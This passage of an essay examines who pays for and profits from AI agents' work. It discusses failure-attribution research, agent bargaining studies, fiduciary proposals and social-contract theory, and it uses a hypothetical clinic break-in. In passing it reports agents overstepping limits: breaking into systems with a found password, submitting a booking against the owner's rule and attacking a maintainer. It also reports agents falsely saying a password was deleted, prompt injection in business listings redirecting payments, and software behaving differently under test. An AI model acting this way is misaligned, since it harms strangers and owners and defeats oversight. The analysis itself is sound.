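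In 117 runs, the agents both finished the job and caused the harm. Someone who checked only the result would have been satisfied, as Ana was with her address list. In one travel booking, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 refused to use an outsider's forged approval number and collected fresh consent from the travellers. It then broke the owner's rule by submitting the booking with the approval number left blank, and the booking went through.

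### Finding the agent and the step

In the last two years, computer scientists have tried to automate finding why a team of agents failed. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected logs of failed jobs from 127 such teams and linked each failure to one agent and one decisive step. The best automated method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time. The best for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time, and some methods did worse than guessing at the step.

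Newer systems do better on the same logs, some of which come from teams assembled by software and others from teams designed by people. In a comparison in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the best systems named the right agent about 68% of the time on both kinds of log. The best result for naming the right step was 47.6% on logs from the software-assembled teams, which average about nine steps. On logs from the human-designed teams, which average 52 steps, the best result is 33.3%, from *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In November, *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) improved on the most accurate of ten other methods by a further two or three percentage points.

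Scores are much higher on some collections of logs. Jin and colleagues' system uses a language model's internal signals for each step to rank the steps by how likely they are to be the cause. The table shows how often the top-ranked step was the cause.

| Collection | How the errors arose | Random guess | Jin and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, teams built by software | Naturally | 16.4% | 45.4% |
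| Who&When, teams designed by people | Naturally | 5.8% | 33.3% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent teams | Naturally | 12.6% | 35.7% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One teams | Naturally | 5.9% | 27.0% |
| AFTraj | Researchers planted two thirds of them | 11.5% | 84.1% |
| Who&When Pro | Researchers planted them | 25.7% | 91.4% |

The system had trained on other logs from the last two collections, which gave it an advantage there. But *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a system on logs with both planted and natural errors and got a similar gap. That system found 90.9% of the planted errors in Who&When Pro and 27.1% of the natural ones in TraceElephant, where the logs are more than four times as long and far fewer are available for training.

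*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) gives another reason to distrust the high scores. In one part of Who&When Pro, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the planted error because of how the error was inserted. Picking the last step with any reasoning, without reading it, was right 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, which had no special training for the test, scored between 56% and 59%. Models trained on these logs scored almost 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added harmless reasoning after the error. A court that relied on such a tool could confidently blame the wrong company.

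The low scores may also be misleading. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several reasonable explanations, and that models score badly partly because the tests accept only one. In the clinic case, the damage would not have happened if C's agent had stopped at the permission check, if Ben's agent had hired someone else, or if nobody had left the password where an agent could find it. Courts are used to choosing among several causes like these.

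The usual definition of a decisive step also leaves out what a court would most want to know. Jin and colleagues define it as the earliest step at which a different action would have made the job succeed. C's agent finished the job, so under this definition there was no decisive step. Firm B's decision to switch off a safety setting would not appear as a step in the log either, because B made it months earlier.

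For these reasons, the 68% is a poor guide to Dana's chances of finding the right agent. A break-in usually leaves better evidence than a bad report written by three agents together, since the clinic's own logs might show which machine connected. The figure matters more for schemes with automatic penalties, like the deposits in Ruan's framework. If software identified the agent at fault and took its deposit, and was no more accurate than on these logs, it would punish the wrong owner about three times in ten.

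### The maintainer who knew the agent but not its operator

Scott Shambaugh, the Matplotlib volunteer, knew which agent had published the attack on him in February 2026, but he did not know who operated it because the operator wrote to him only anonymously.

A compulsory register of agents and their operators would have identified the agent's operator to Shambaugh. It would not have shown whether the operator had told the agent to attack critics, had written instructions that made this likely, or had left it alone. Even if the agent acted on its own, as the operator claimed, the operator could still be at fault for not supervising it. To judge that, Shambaugh would need the agent's instructions and logs, but the operator usually holds these and has the most reason to change them.

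Even an operator with full logs can be slow to recognise its own agents, as OpenAI was after the break-in at Hugging Face.

### What records can settle

In December 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* summarised a closed workshop in Washington on these questions. Most logging systems are designed as if an identifiable person were behind each action, and participants warned of a "traceability crisis" as agents work across companies without a lasting identity. They wanted minimum identity and accountability standards that work on every platform, and records that stay with an agent as it moves between systems. Two months later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which, according to *Agents of Chaos*, prioritises agent identity, authorisation and security.

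Standards like these would have stopped some of the attacks on Ash. If Ash had accepted important orders only with Chris's digital signature, an outsider who used his display name would have failed. Pidlisnyi's principal bindings could provide the key for checking that signature.

They would have helped less with the constitution. Ash had Chris's permission to manage the chat server, so every removal of a member would have had a valid chain of authority leading back to Chris. The outsider who wrote the rules would not appear in that chain. Somebody who read only the signed records might conclude that Chris was responsible, which would make him the kind of "moral crumple zone" that Elish describes. To find the outsider, an investigator would also need a copy of what the agent had read, and storing everything it read would expose many private messages.

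Signing a record also doesn't make an agent's report true. Ash could have signed its statement that the password was gone, and the email would still have been in the mailbox. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by recording the final state of every workspace as well as the messages. They could do so because all traffic in their test went through one gateway, and they treated runs that bypassed it as invalid evidence. C's agent logged in to the clinic directly, so they would have treated its break-in as invalid evidence too.

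Good records could still settle a lot for Dana by showing who hired whom, and that nobody in the chain had given permission to enter the clinic's system. That would help Ana and Ben more than Dana, since it suggests they authorised nothing improper. Whether firm C should have noticed the stray password, or firm B should have left the safety setting on, depends on what people knew and did before the job began. The evidence for that is in test results, emails and old configuration files, not in any passport.

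This weakens the case for making Dana wait while a court works out exact shares. The Washington workshop group saw value in assigning responsibility in advance, for instance through strict liability, so that each company knows which part of an agent's life cycle it is responsible for. Many participants may have had such delays in mind. The drawback is that if the owner always pays, Chris pays for what Natalie got his agent to do, unless he can recover the money from her. But if firm C has to pay Dana first and the companies argue about causes afterwards, she still gets her £30,000, and a mistake in tracing the fault changes only how the companies split the bill.

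## Who gains from an agent's work and whom it must serve

Most jobs cause no damage like the clinic's, so the people behind the agents have earnings to divide instead of a loss. Rules about damage don't help much with dividing earnings. Making firm C pay Dana wouldn't settle whether £80 was a fair price for its work, or whether Ana's agent should have looked for somebody cheaper than Ben.

### How the money moves now

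Contracts and prices mostly decide who gets what an agent earns. Several groups can claim a share.

| Claimant | What they put in | How they usually get paid |
|---|---|---|
| Creators | The model and the software around it | Subscriptions, or a charge for the amount of text the model processes |
| Operator | The running of the agent | The price of the service, such as Ben's £200 |
| Owner | The money and the purpose of the job | Whatever is left after paying the others |
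| End user | The instruction | Wages, like Eli, or the goods and the time saved, like a private shopper |
| Platform | A place where buyers and sellers meet | Commissions, advertising and access fees |
| People whose writing, code or data the agent used | Their earlier work | Usually nothing for the particular job, unless they sold a licence |

Ana is both owner and operator, so she gets the £800 that is left. She probably also has the rights to the finished list, since providers' terms usually give users the output. Ben earns the difference between the £200 he charged for a job and the £80 he paid for part of it. If C's agent used a volunteer's free address-checking program, the volunteer gets nothing. In Pidlisnyi's early software, each agent had a named beneficiary, but his current draft leaves payment to other documents.

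### Should the loss follow the gain?

Some people would divide losses the same way as gains. This resembles *enterprise liability*, the principle that a business should bear the accidents that typically come with its activities, which helps explain why employers pay for harm caused by their employees' carelessness. A company treats strangers unfairly if it keeps the profits and leaves them with the injuries. IMDA's group similarly suggested that losses from agents follow the distribution of benefits.

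This gives strange results in Ana's chain. She kept 80% of the £1,000, Ben kept 12% and firm C got 8%, so they would owe Dana £24,000, £3,600 and £2,400. Ana would pay ten times as much as the firm whose agent broke in. Firm C would also have little reason to test its agent, because an untested agent might cause an average of £300 of damage per job, and the firm would pay only £24 of that.

Gains are also hard to define. If firm C spends £85 on computing for the £80 job, it has gained nothing and would owe nothing. OpenAI's agents didn't improve their scores by breaking into Hugging Face, so nobody might have to pay for that attack under a rule based on actual gains. Under a weaker rule, everyone could have to hand over what they earned from a harmful job, but Dana would then get at most £1,000.

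The principle works better across many jobs. If one job in 10,000 goes as badly as Dana's, then 10,000 jobs earn £10 million and cause £30,000 of damage. A levy of 0.3% on everyone's earnings would cover the damage, at £2.40 a job for Ana, 36p for Ben and 24p for firm C. Firms with bad safety records would have to pay a higher levy, or careful firms would pay for careless ones. The principle is a reasonable way to fund insurance, but using it to divide one large bill mostly penalises whoever had the most valuable use for the work.

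Courts have sometimes applied enterprise liability to activities not run for profit. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship opened the valves of a floating drydock, which partly sank. The court made the government pay because such accidents were characteristic of the activity, although the Coast Guard wasn't running the ship for profit. On that reasoning, firm C's liability depends mainly on whether getting around a permission check is a typical risk of running agents, and its £80 fee hardly matters.

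### Price or contribution

Ana, Ben and firm C divided the £1,000 by agreeing prices. The alternative is to pay each party according to its contribution, usually calculated as its *Shapley value*. This is the average amount a party adds when the parties join the job one at a time, taken over every possible order of joining.

This requires knowing what each smaller group could have earned. Assume that nothing happens without Ana, whose records they are, and that:

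- Ana alone would earn £400, because her own agent could do part of the work.
- Ana and Ben would earn £700.
- Ana and firm C would earn £850.
- All three together earn £1,000.

Three parties can join in six orders.

| Order of joining | Ana adds | Ben adds | Firm C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, firm C | £400 | £300 | £300 |
| Ana, firm C, Ben | £400 | £150 | £450 |
| Ben, Ana, firm C | £700 | £0 | £300 |
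| Ben, firm C, Ana | £1,000 | £0 | £0 |
| Firm C, Ana, Ben | £850 | £150 | £0 |
| Firm C, Ben, Ana | £1,000 | £0 | £0 |
| **Average** | **£725** | **£100** | **£175** |

Firm C would get £95 more than its agreed price, £75 of it from Ana and £20 from Ben. This may seem fairer because firm C did much of the work, though its low price probably reflects competition. Suppose a firm D could do the same work. With four parties, the calculation gives firm C only £62.50, less than the £80 it was paid. It also gives £62.50 to firm D, which did no work, because D could have done the job.

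The answer also depends on who counts as a party. If the job is impossible without firm A's model, firm A has as strong a claim as Ana, and the two would get £500 each if there were no other parties. The electricity supplier could make the same argument. The amounts that smaller groups would have earned are guesses too, and each party has a reason to exaggerate its own importance. With ten parties, there are 3,628,800 possible orders of joining, although software can estimate the average from a sample of them.

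Contribution is an even worse way to assign blame. On these assumptions, the damage to the clinic happens whenever both Ana and firm C take part, so the same method would charge them £15,000 each and Ben nothing. It treats Ana's ordinary request as equal to the break-in, because neither could have caused the loss alone.

Agreed prices are therefore more practical for most jobs, because nobody has to estimate what would have happened otherwise and a party that thinks the price is too low can refuse. Contribution is more useful when a party had no chance to refuse, as with the volunteer whose program C's agent used, or when partners agree on the formula in advance.

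### Bargaining with a better agent

A price is easier to defend if both sides could bargain on similar terms, and people with weaker agents may not be able to. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this in December 2025 with 69 of the company's employees. Each got $100, and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then negotiated over the employees' belongings in an online marketplace, with no human approving the deals.

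The marketplace ran in four versions at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. In one of the all-Opus versions, the deals were real and people exchanged the goods afterwards. Agents in that version made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

An Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than a Haiku agent, and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are large relative to the average price of $20.05. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

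People with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed version and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. This weakens the defence of agreed prices, because Ana can't refuse a bad deal that looks fair to her. The participants were volunteers from one company, and Anthropic sells both models. But it assigned the models at random, so the price gap is good evidence for this market.

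An earlier simulation found smaller losses for buyers. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), agents bargained over real products, from electronics to houses. The seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent knew its owner's budget. A weak model buying from a strong one paid 1% to 2% more than a strong buyer would have, while a weak model selling to a strong one received 7% to 14% less. On Ben's £200 job, a 2% difference would be £4, and a gap like the one in Project Deal would be about £24.

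Some agents also exceeded the buyer's budget, GPT-3.5 in about 6% of cases and the small model Qwen2.5-7B in about 12%. Buyers with bigger budgets got smaller discounts, partly because their agents accepted any price within the budget. These models are old now, but the smaller discounts are a useful warning to Eli, who told the agent how much it could spend.

Newer results make it less clear that the stronger model wins. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer had information about likely demand for a product that the seller lacked, and the two bargained over quantity and payment. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one did better. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the gains and a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2%. This pattern did not hold across companies. Alibaba's best model,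 though highly capable, kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' models.

The largest influence on how the agents split the gains was a number in their instructions that set how much they lost from delay. It explained 90% of the variation. This doesn't contradict Project Deal, because participants there asked for a style of bargaining, whereas Liang and Xu's agents were given a number and knew each other's. Stronger models were still better at protecting their owners from losses. The weakest group accepted deals that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest group never did.

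Knowing more than the other side doesn't reliably help either. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested five models in cases where only the seller's agent had full information. Game theory predicts that the seller should do better in such cases, but the buyer's agent took well over half the gains with every model. A seller who knows her goods well could lose that advantage by using an agent.

How quickly a business replies can matter more than any of this. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which customers' agents looked for restaurants and building contractors. The agents took the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never took the third, which gave fast businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Firm C might have won its £80 job just by replying first. Hidden instructions in a business's description could make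 some weaker models, including GPT-4o, send all their payments to that business, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every trick.

### Agents with more than one master

An agent may also bargain badly because it isn't working only for its owner. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), gives the example of Amazon's shopping assistant, which can buy products from other companies' websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app. Amazon has reasons to keep customers in the app, collect data on what they buy elsewhere and favour its advertisers, and customers can't see how the assistant weighs these interests against theirs. The brief doesn't show that the assistant steers anyone.

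A company could influence the outcome without interfering with the recommendation itself. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) simulated a shopping assistant in which one model asked the shopper a question and another recommended a product without knowing who the sponsor was. Suppose one pair of headphones is best for comfort, a rival pair is much better on another feature, and their battery life is the same. A shopper asked to choose between comfort and battery life will honestly say comfort, even if the other feature matters most to her. The second model then recommends the comfortable pair.

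With neutral questions, the sponsored product won 40% of the 40 test cases. When Li told the first model to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's, it won 70%. When Li only mentioned that the platform would benefit, the result didn't change. The shoppers were simulated and the model was explicitly told to slant its questions, so the test doesn't show that companies do this. But it does show that an auditor would have to check the questions as well as the recommendations. Another model checked 20 of the manipulated cases and judged every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer. It found the problem only when it also judged whether the question had covered the important features.

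Owners have some defences. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models that favoured sponsored products and found that a user instruction of roughly two dozen words removed the effect in all of them, except when the sponsored products were harmful. An independent agent may also serve a buyer better than the platform does. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tested how models choose among Amazon sellers and found that they gave more weight to ratings and price than Amazon's own algorithm did, which favoured goods that Amazon sold or shipped.

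Labelling adverts is only a partial safeguard. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes experiments in which shopping agents penalised products labelled "Sponsored" but favoured ones that the platform endorsed. A platform could therefore avoid the penalty by endorsing products from sellers who pay it.

### A duty of loyalty

Genasci Smith and colleagues want the law to treat the companies behind some agents as *fiduciaries*, people who must put someone else's interests before their own, as a lawyer must for a client. The duty would fall on both developers and deployers, which avoids Cheong and colleagues' objection that software can't be loyal. The companies would have to:

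- disclose referral fees and other business relationships that could affect the agent's choices
- stop the agent from steering users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm the users' interests
- use the data only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user agrees to more
- get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial ones.

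Genasci Smith and colleagues don't think disclosure is enough, because users never see the options the agent rejected. They would start with health care and finance, where professionals already have similar duties. Existing agency law wouldn't impose the duty on these companies by itself, so Congress would have to pass a law.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published a draft proposal for consumer agents in June 2026. According to a summary quoted in CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, an agent with access to sensitive data "must behave in fiduciary-like manner to protect users." Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in the Senate on 21 July, and it went to the Commerce Committee.

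The June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) would require platforms with more than 50 million US customers to let people send agents of their choice. Providers of these agents would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which could remove them for breaking the rules. An agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause her foreseeable harm or use her data for advertising. It would have to keep records she could see. No contract or form of consent could waive these duties. Providers could still charge their users, and platforms could charge reasonable fees for heavy use.

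Under one rule in the draft, an agent would need the user's specific permission to pass its authority to another company's agent, and the second agent would owe the user the same duties as the first. If the rule applied to Ana's job, her agent would have had to ask her before hiring Ben's. But the draft covers only dealings on large platforms, so her job would probably fall outside it.

The draft is weaker than the Stanford proposal in one respect. It places most duties on the agent and requires the provider to take "reasonable measures" to make the agent comply. The agent's violations count against the provider only if they form a pattern, so a provider with sensible safeguards might not be held responsible for a single expensive violation.

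Critics have raised several other problems. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, argues in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026) that nobody can yet reliably record why an agent did something. Agents also have to guess what their users want, and an honest mistake can look just like favouritism. For example, Alexa might pick a more expensive kettle from Amazon because it assumed the customer wanted fast delivery. Auditors could partly solve this by comparing thousands of choices, since honest mistakes shouldn't all favour Amazon. Goodman also worries about giving the FTC control of the register now that the president can fire its commissioners.

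The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill doesn't specify who bears the loss when a registered agent exceeds its instructions, for example by booking a far more expensive New York hotel than the user expected. The bill also doesn't cover agents that work through the user's own browser, such as Perplexity's Comet. Its limits on using data could push providers from advertising towards subscriptions. People who can't afford a good agent might then use a weak one and, as in Project Deal, not notice what it costs them.

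A loyal agent can still harm other people. C's agent finished the job its customer had paid for, and the personal assistant that hacked a server was trying to get Alice into her class. The June draft mentions harm to the user but not to strangers. It lets users, large platforms and agents complain to the FTC, but Dana is none of these.

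## Who has agreed to the contract

Calling rules a contract suggests that the people they cover agreed to them. Ana accepted firm B's terms by clicking a button, but she has never dealt with firm C, and Dana has not agreed to anything. Whether "social contract" is the right name for rules covering all of them depends on what counts as agreement.

### Three kinds of agreement

An ordinary contract is a deal between particular people, such as Ana's promise to pay Ben £200. In a social contract based on *actual consent*, the members of a whole society accept a common authority, openly or tacitly, for instance by continuing to live there. In a social contract based on *hypothetical consent*, the rules are justified if everyone could reasonably accept them in a fair situation, even if nobody has actually accepted them.

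The best starting point for agents is Thomas Hobbes's *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). When one person acts for another, Hobbes calls the first the "actor" and the second the "author". The actor's promises bind the author as if the author had made them in person, but only within the authority the author gave. If Ana lets her agent spend up to £500, she is the author of its promise to pay Ben £200, but not of a promise to pay him £600. Hobbes thought that people who deal with an actor without knowing its authority do so at their own risk, so Ben should ask for proof, which Pidlisnyi's signed delegations could provide. Modern rules on automated contracts often protect Ben more. If the actor had no authority at all, Hobbes holds only the actor to the promise, which is little use to Ben when the actor is software with no money.

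Hobbes also says that a thing that can't think, such as a church, a hospital or a bridge, can have an overseer who acts for it. Such a thing can't be an author, so the overseer's authority has to come from the thing's owners or governors, and only where a government exists. An AI agent is in the opposite position, since it acts for a person. But the passage still implies that a protocol can't make software a party in its own right. A state would have to do that, as it would for an A-corp.

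David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), denied that most governments rest on consent. He thought staying in a country shows consent only if a person believes she has a choice. A poor worker who speaks no foreign language and lives on each day's wages can't leave. Hume compared him to a man who was carried onto a ship in his sleep and would drown if he left it. A similar objection applies to the argument that Dana accepted the risk of agents by connecting her clinic to the internet. Hume's best example of tacit consent was a foreigner who learns a country's laws before settling there. Ben would resemble this foreigner if he read a network's rules and then joined it to find work.

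John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), avoids the problem by imagining an agreement. People choose the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or place in it. They can't favour themselves, so whatever they choose is fair. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that an imaginary agreement can't bind anybody. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls meant the agreement as a way to work out what our existing beliefs about fairness commit us to, not as a source of new obligations. This reply works for judging rules, but a judge could not order Ana to pay on the grounds that she would have agreed behind a veil.

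The business ethicists Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee tried to combine actual and hypothetical consent. Freeman and Harris (2009) explain that hypothetical consent alone seemed too abstract for business, so Donaldson and Dunfee added the real norms of particular companies and industries. In their theory, members of a community have to follow its norms as long as those norms respect certain universal ones, called "hypernorms". An agent network could be such a community. Its members could choose their own voting rules, but presumably not a rule that let them damage strangers' records.

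The weak point is how members show consent. Donaldson and Dunfee relied partly on people not leaving as evidence that they consented. Strong and Ringer (2000) studied workplace drug testing in *An examination of integrative social contracts theory* and concluded that this kind of implied consent may be weaker than the theory assumed. Leaving an agent network is usually easier than leaving a job, though not for someone like Ben if he gets most of his income from it.

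### Society in the loop

In *Society-in-the-Loop*, the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan (2017) proposed an "algorithmic social contract", a pact between human stakeholders, mediated by machines. He argues that the common advice to keep a human in the loop works for an aircraft's autopilot, because everyone wants the plane to land safely and a pilot can watch for errors. It works less well for software that steers millions of cars, because people disagree about what the software should aim for. Society then has to settle how to trade one value against another, such as privacy against security, and who benefits and who bears the burdens.

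Rahwan's main example, the driverless car, is close to Dana's case. Passengers buy or hire the cars, so a manufacturer may protect passengers at the expense of pedestrians, who have no say in the design. He compares the choice to setting a speed limit. A limit of zero would prevent every accident but make cars useless, so regulators look for a balance the public can accept and adjust it as they learn.

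He suggests several ways to do the same for algorithms. Surveys can show regulators what people want, and one he helped create had already collected more than 30 million decisions about dilemmas for driverless cars. Auditors can test how a system behaves, which reveals more than reading its code. They also have to monitor it in ordinary use, because software may detect a test and behave differently, as some diesel cars did in emissions tests. Government regulation and industry standards would then turn the public's expectations into rules.

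Of the proposals that use the phrase, Rahwan's best deserves the name "social contract", because the people who bear the harms are among its parties. Pidlisnyi's system is closer to a technical standard, and AgentCity to a club's constitution. But even in Rahwan's proposal, answering a survey isn't the same as agreeing to be bound by the result, and Rahwan doesn't specify whose society should decide when an agent's creator, owner and victim live in different countries. Chung and Schiff (2025) found a similar problem in *AI and the Social Contract*, which compares the use of AI in public governance with five classic theories. They conclude that AI's global reach and its mixture of public and private control reveal gaps in the theories.

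### Hobbes, Rousseau and Rawls in AgentCity

Ruan and Zhang claim to combine ideas from Hobbes, Rousseau and Rawls in a "computational social contract". They take from Hobbes the idea that promises mean little without enforcement. Smart contracts can collect penalties automatically, which Ruan and Zhang call "the sword without the sovereign". They take from Rousseau the general will, which is the common interest as opposed to the sum of private interests, and identify it with the settings that AgentCity's human adjudicators choose. They take from Rawls the idea that all agents should face the same rules, regardless of their abilities or owners.

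The claim about Hobbes is only partly right, because the system does have a sovereign: a panel of at least five adjudicators can freeze agents, order penalties and amend the constitution. The claim about Rousseau is weaker, because the people who fund the system define its purpose and the agents have no vote on the rules for evaluating their work. The result may be sensible, but it is the will of the funders and adjudicators, which others under the rules may not share.

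The Rawls claim confuses two kinds of fairness. As the philosopher Jon Mandle explains, Rawls used the term "formal justice" for applying rules consistently to everyone, whatever the rules are. An unjust rule can pass that test. AgentCity's method of choosing between bids shows the difference. By default, each bid gets this score:

0.6 × (reputation × fit) + 0.4 × (1 − price ÷ budget)

Suppose a job has a budget of £100 and two agents fit it equally well, at 0.9. One has a reputation of 0.8 and charges £80, so it scores 0.432 + 0.08 = 0.512. The other is new and starts with the standard reputation of 0.5. To get the same score, it has to charge £39.50. The same formula applies to both agents, but the newcomer's owner has to accept about half as much for the job.

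Favouring a good record may still be reasonable, and AgentCity also limits how much of the work one agent can win. But anyone defending the formula as fair in Rawls's sense would have to show that people would choose it without knowing whether they were the newcomer.

Ruan and Zhang add the condition that an honest agent should not, on average, lose by joining. This condition is closer to John Locke than to Rawls. A deal can leave everyone better off and still be very unequal, as in Locke's social contract, where people know their own wealth and position when they agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Locke therefore thought most people would give up equal political rights to men of property, because even an unequal society was better for them than none.

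Treating agents equally also doesn't treat their owners equally. Each agent gets a vote, so an owner with 100 agents has 100 votes, while Ana has one. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes the parties behind Rawls's veil as agents or trustees who choose the rules under which the people they represent would do best. On that reading, the owners have to be equal, so the votes would have to belong to people, and the agents would at most cast them.

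### Only owners can make promises

*Artificial Leviathan* (2024) simulates a social contract among agents built on language models. The agents compete for food and land, and one can agree to obey another in return for protection. The state of nature ends when every agent obeys a single sovereign, directly or through others. But an agent in a simulation has nothing of its own to give up and can't be held accountable for breaking an agreement, so it's hard to see what its consent would add. This leads to the objection that a social contract for agents has no parties.

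The reply is to accept this and treat the owners as the parties to the contract, with agents as actors in Hobbes's sense. Pidlisnyi's chains of authority already start with a person or organisation. The answer might change if agents one day had interests of their own. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Mark Burgess imagines society treating agents first as objects, then as minors and only later as responsible individuals. Hobbes similarly thought that children could not be authors until they had the use of reason.

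Burgess bases his August 2026 paper on promise theory, which describes systems made of independent parts. An "agent" can be a person, a company or a program, and no agent may promise anything on behalf of another. He means this as a fact about control more than as a moral rule. Ana can't promise that firm C's agent will stay out of clinics, because she doesn't control it, but she can promise to let her own agent hire only one other agent. Ben can promise to pay if the agent he hires causes damage, which makes him what Hobbes calls a surety, someone who undertakes to do what another person fails to do. A contract for a network of agents would consist of many promises that each owner could keep, and nobody could sign it for everyone.

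The theory is less helpful on who should pay. Burgess argues that whoever receives an offer or request chooses whether to accept it and is responsible for that choice. The agent is responsible for acting on the model's suggestions, and its owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent. But he also holds a tool's configuration responsible for granting access when a request arrives. Taken literally, that would make Dana's clinic partly responsible because its login page accepted a stolen password, even though accepting a password isn't agreeing to a visit. Burgess does expect the agent to clean up any mess involving outsiders, and he leaves it to each society to decide how to do justice.

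### People who never joined

Dana's position is the hardest for any contract theory to account for. Hobbes wrote that "no man is obliged by a covenant whereof he is not author". Hume's example of a passenger carried aboard a ship while asleep rules out the argument that she consented by doing nothing.

One reply is that a contract can help Dana without binding her. Ana, Ben and firm C would not need her permission to set up a fund that outsiders could claim from, but they would need it to reduce her rights, for example by limiting her claim to £1,000. So her not joining matters less than whether the members use the contract to reduce what they owe her. Outsiders usually can't enforce a private contract, so either the fund's terms or a law would have to give them a right to claim.

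The other reply relies on hypothetical consent. Suppose people had to choose a rule for accidents like Dana's without knowing which of the four they would be. The table uses the levy of 0.3% of earnings from the earlier example of 10,000 jobs.

| Rule | Ana | Ben | Firm C | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody compensates Dana | £800 | £120 | £80 | −£30,000 |
| Firm C pays for everything | £800 | £120 | −£29,920 | £0 |
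| Everyone pays a levy into a fund | £797.60 | £119.64 | £79.76 | £0 |

Rahwan describes a proposal to program driverless cars with the *maximin* rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that option is the levy, because nobody loses money overall. Ana, who knows her own position, would save £2.40 by choosing the first rule. Rawls's parties know general facts about economics, so they would probably also charge firms with bad records more.

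Rawls designed his test for a society's basic institutions, so it is better suited to judging a country's accident law than to settling one bill. It gives legislators a reason to include Dana, but it doesn't provide any money, and they would still have to pass the law.

### The people who write the protocol

Someone has to write the rules before anybody can join, and that person can favour their own interests. Hume wrote that after the English revolution of 1688, a majority of 700 people decided who would rule nearly ten million. He also thought that less than a tenth of the people bound by the laws of ancient Athens had voted for them. Agent networks start with even fewer people making the rules. Pidlisnyi's software has one maintainer. AgentCity comes with four kinds of "clerk" agent that register members, run debates, check proposals and turn approved ones into code. Members can't elect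 the clerks, and Ruan and Zhang leave elections to future work.

Ruan acknowledges this weakness, writing that making his framework legitimate "requires additional theoretical work", especially on when its decisions "command the assent of all participants". He also worries that some of its more than sixty oversight bodies could come under the influence of those they supervise. He would detect this by comparing each body's decisions with its official task, but the bodies that do the checking get their powers from the same constitution. A board of humans has final oversight, and he still has to work out the limits of its authority and whom it answers to.

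Defenders can reply that nobody has to join. If Ana dislikes one network's terms, she can use another, and competition may keep the terms fair. This reply is good for a small network but weakens as more of Ana's suppliers and customers join the same one. Once refusing its terms means losing her business, her position is closer to that of Hume's passenger than to that of his foreigner.

A better reply is that experts can write the rules if the people affected can later change them. Rahwan accepts much of the journalist Walter Lippmann's warning that ordinary people can't know enough to decide every policy question, but argues that experts alone can't decide what a society should value. Specialists could therefore write the signature format, while a public body decided how much risk strangers should bear and who should pay when things go wrong.

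### Binding people who did not sign

Even a fair and open contract doesn't bind firm C if the firm never signs it. There are three main ways to reach parties that haven't signed, and they work best together.

| Method | What it needs | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A statute | A legislature willing to act, a way to identify the operator, and courts that can reach it | Operators abroad, and agents that nobody can trace |
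| A condition of access to a platform or market | A gatekeeper who controls something people want and can recognise agents | Anyone who gets in another way, and victims outside the platform |
| Insurance | An insurer who can estimate the risk, and a law or customer that demands cover | Uninsured operators, and victims whose losses the policy excludes |

Of these, only a statute can bind firm C without its agreement and give Dana a right to claim. Its authority doesn't depend on her consent to that particular law. Hume called consent the best and most sacred foundation for government, but he thought it so rare that government must have other foundations too. In a democracy, Dana can at least vote for lawmakers, but a foreign operator can't, and the law may not reach it anyway.

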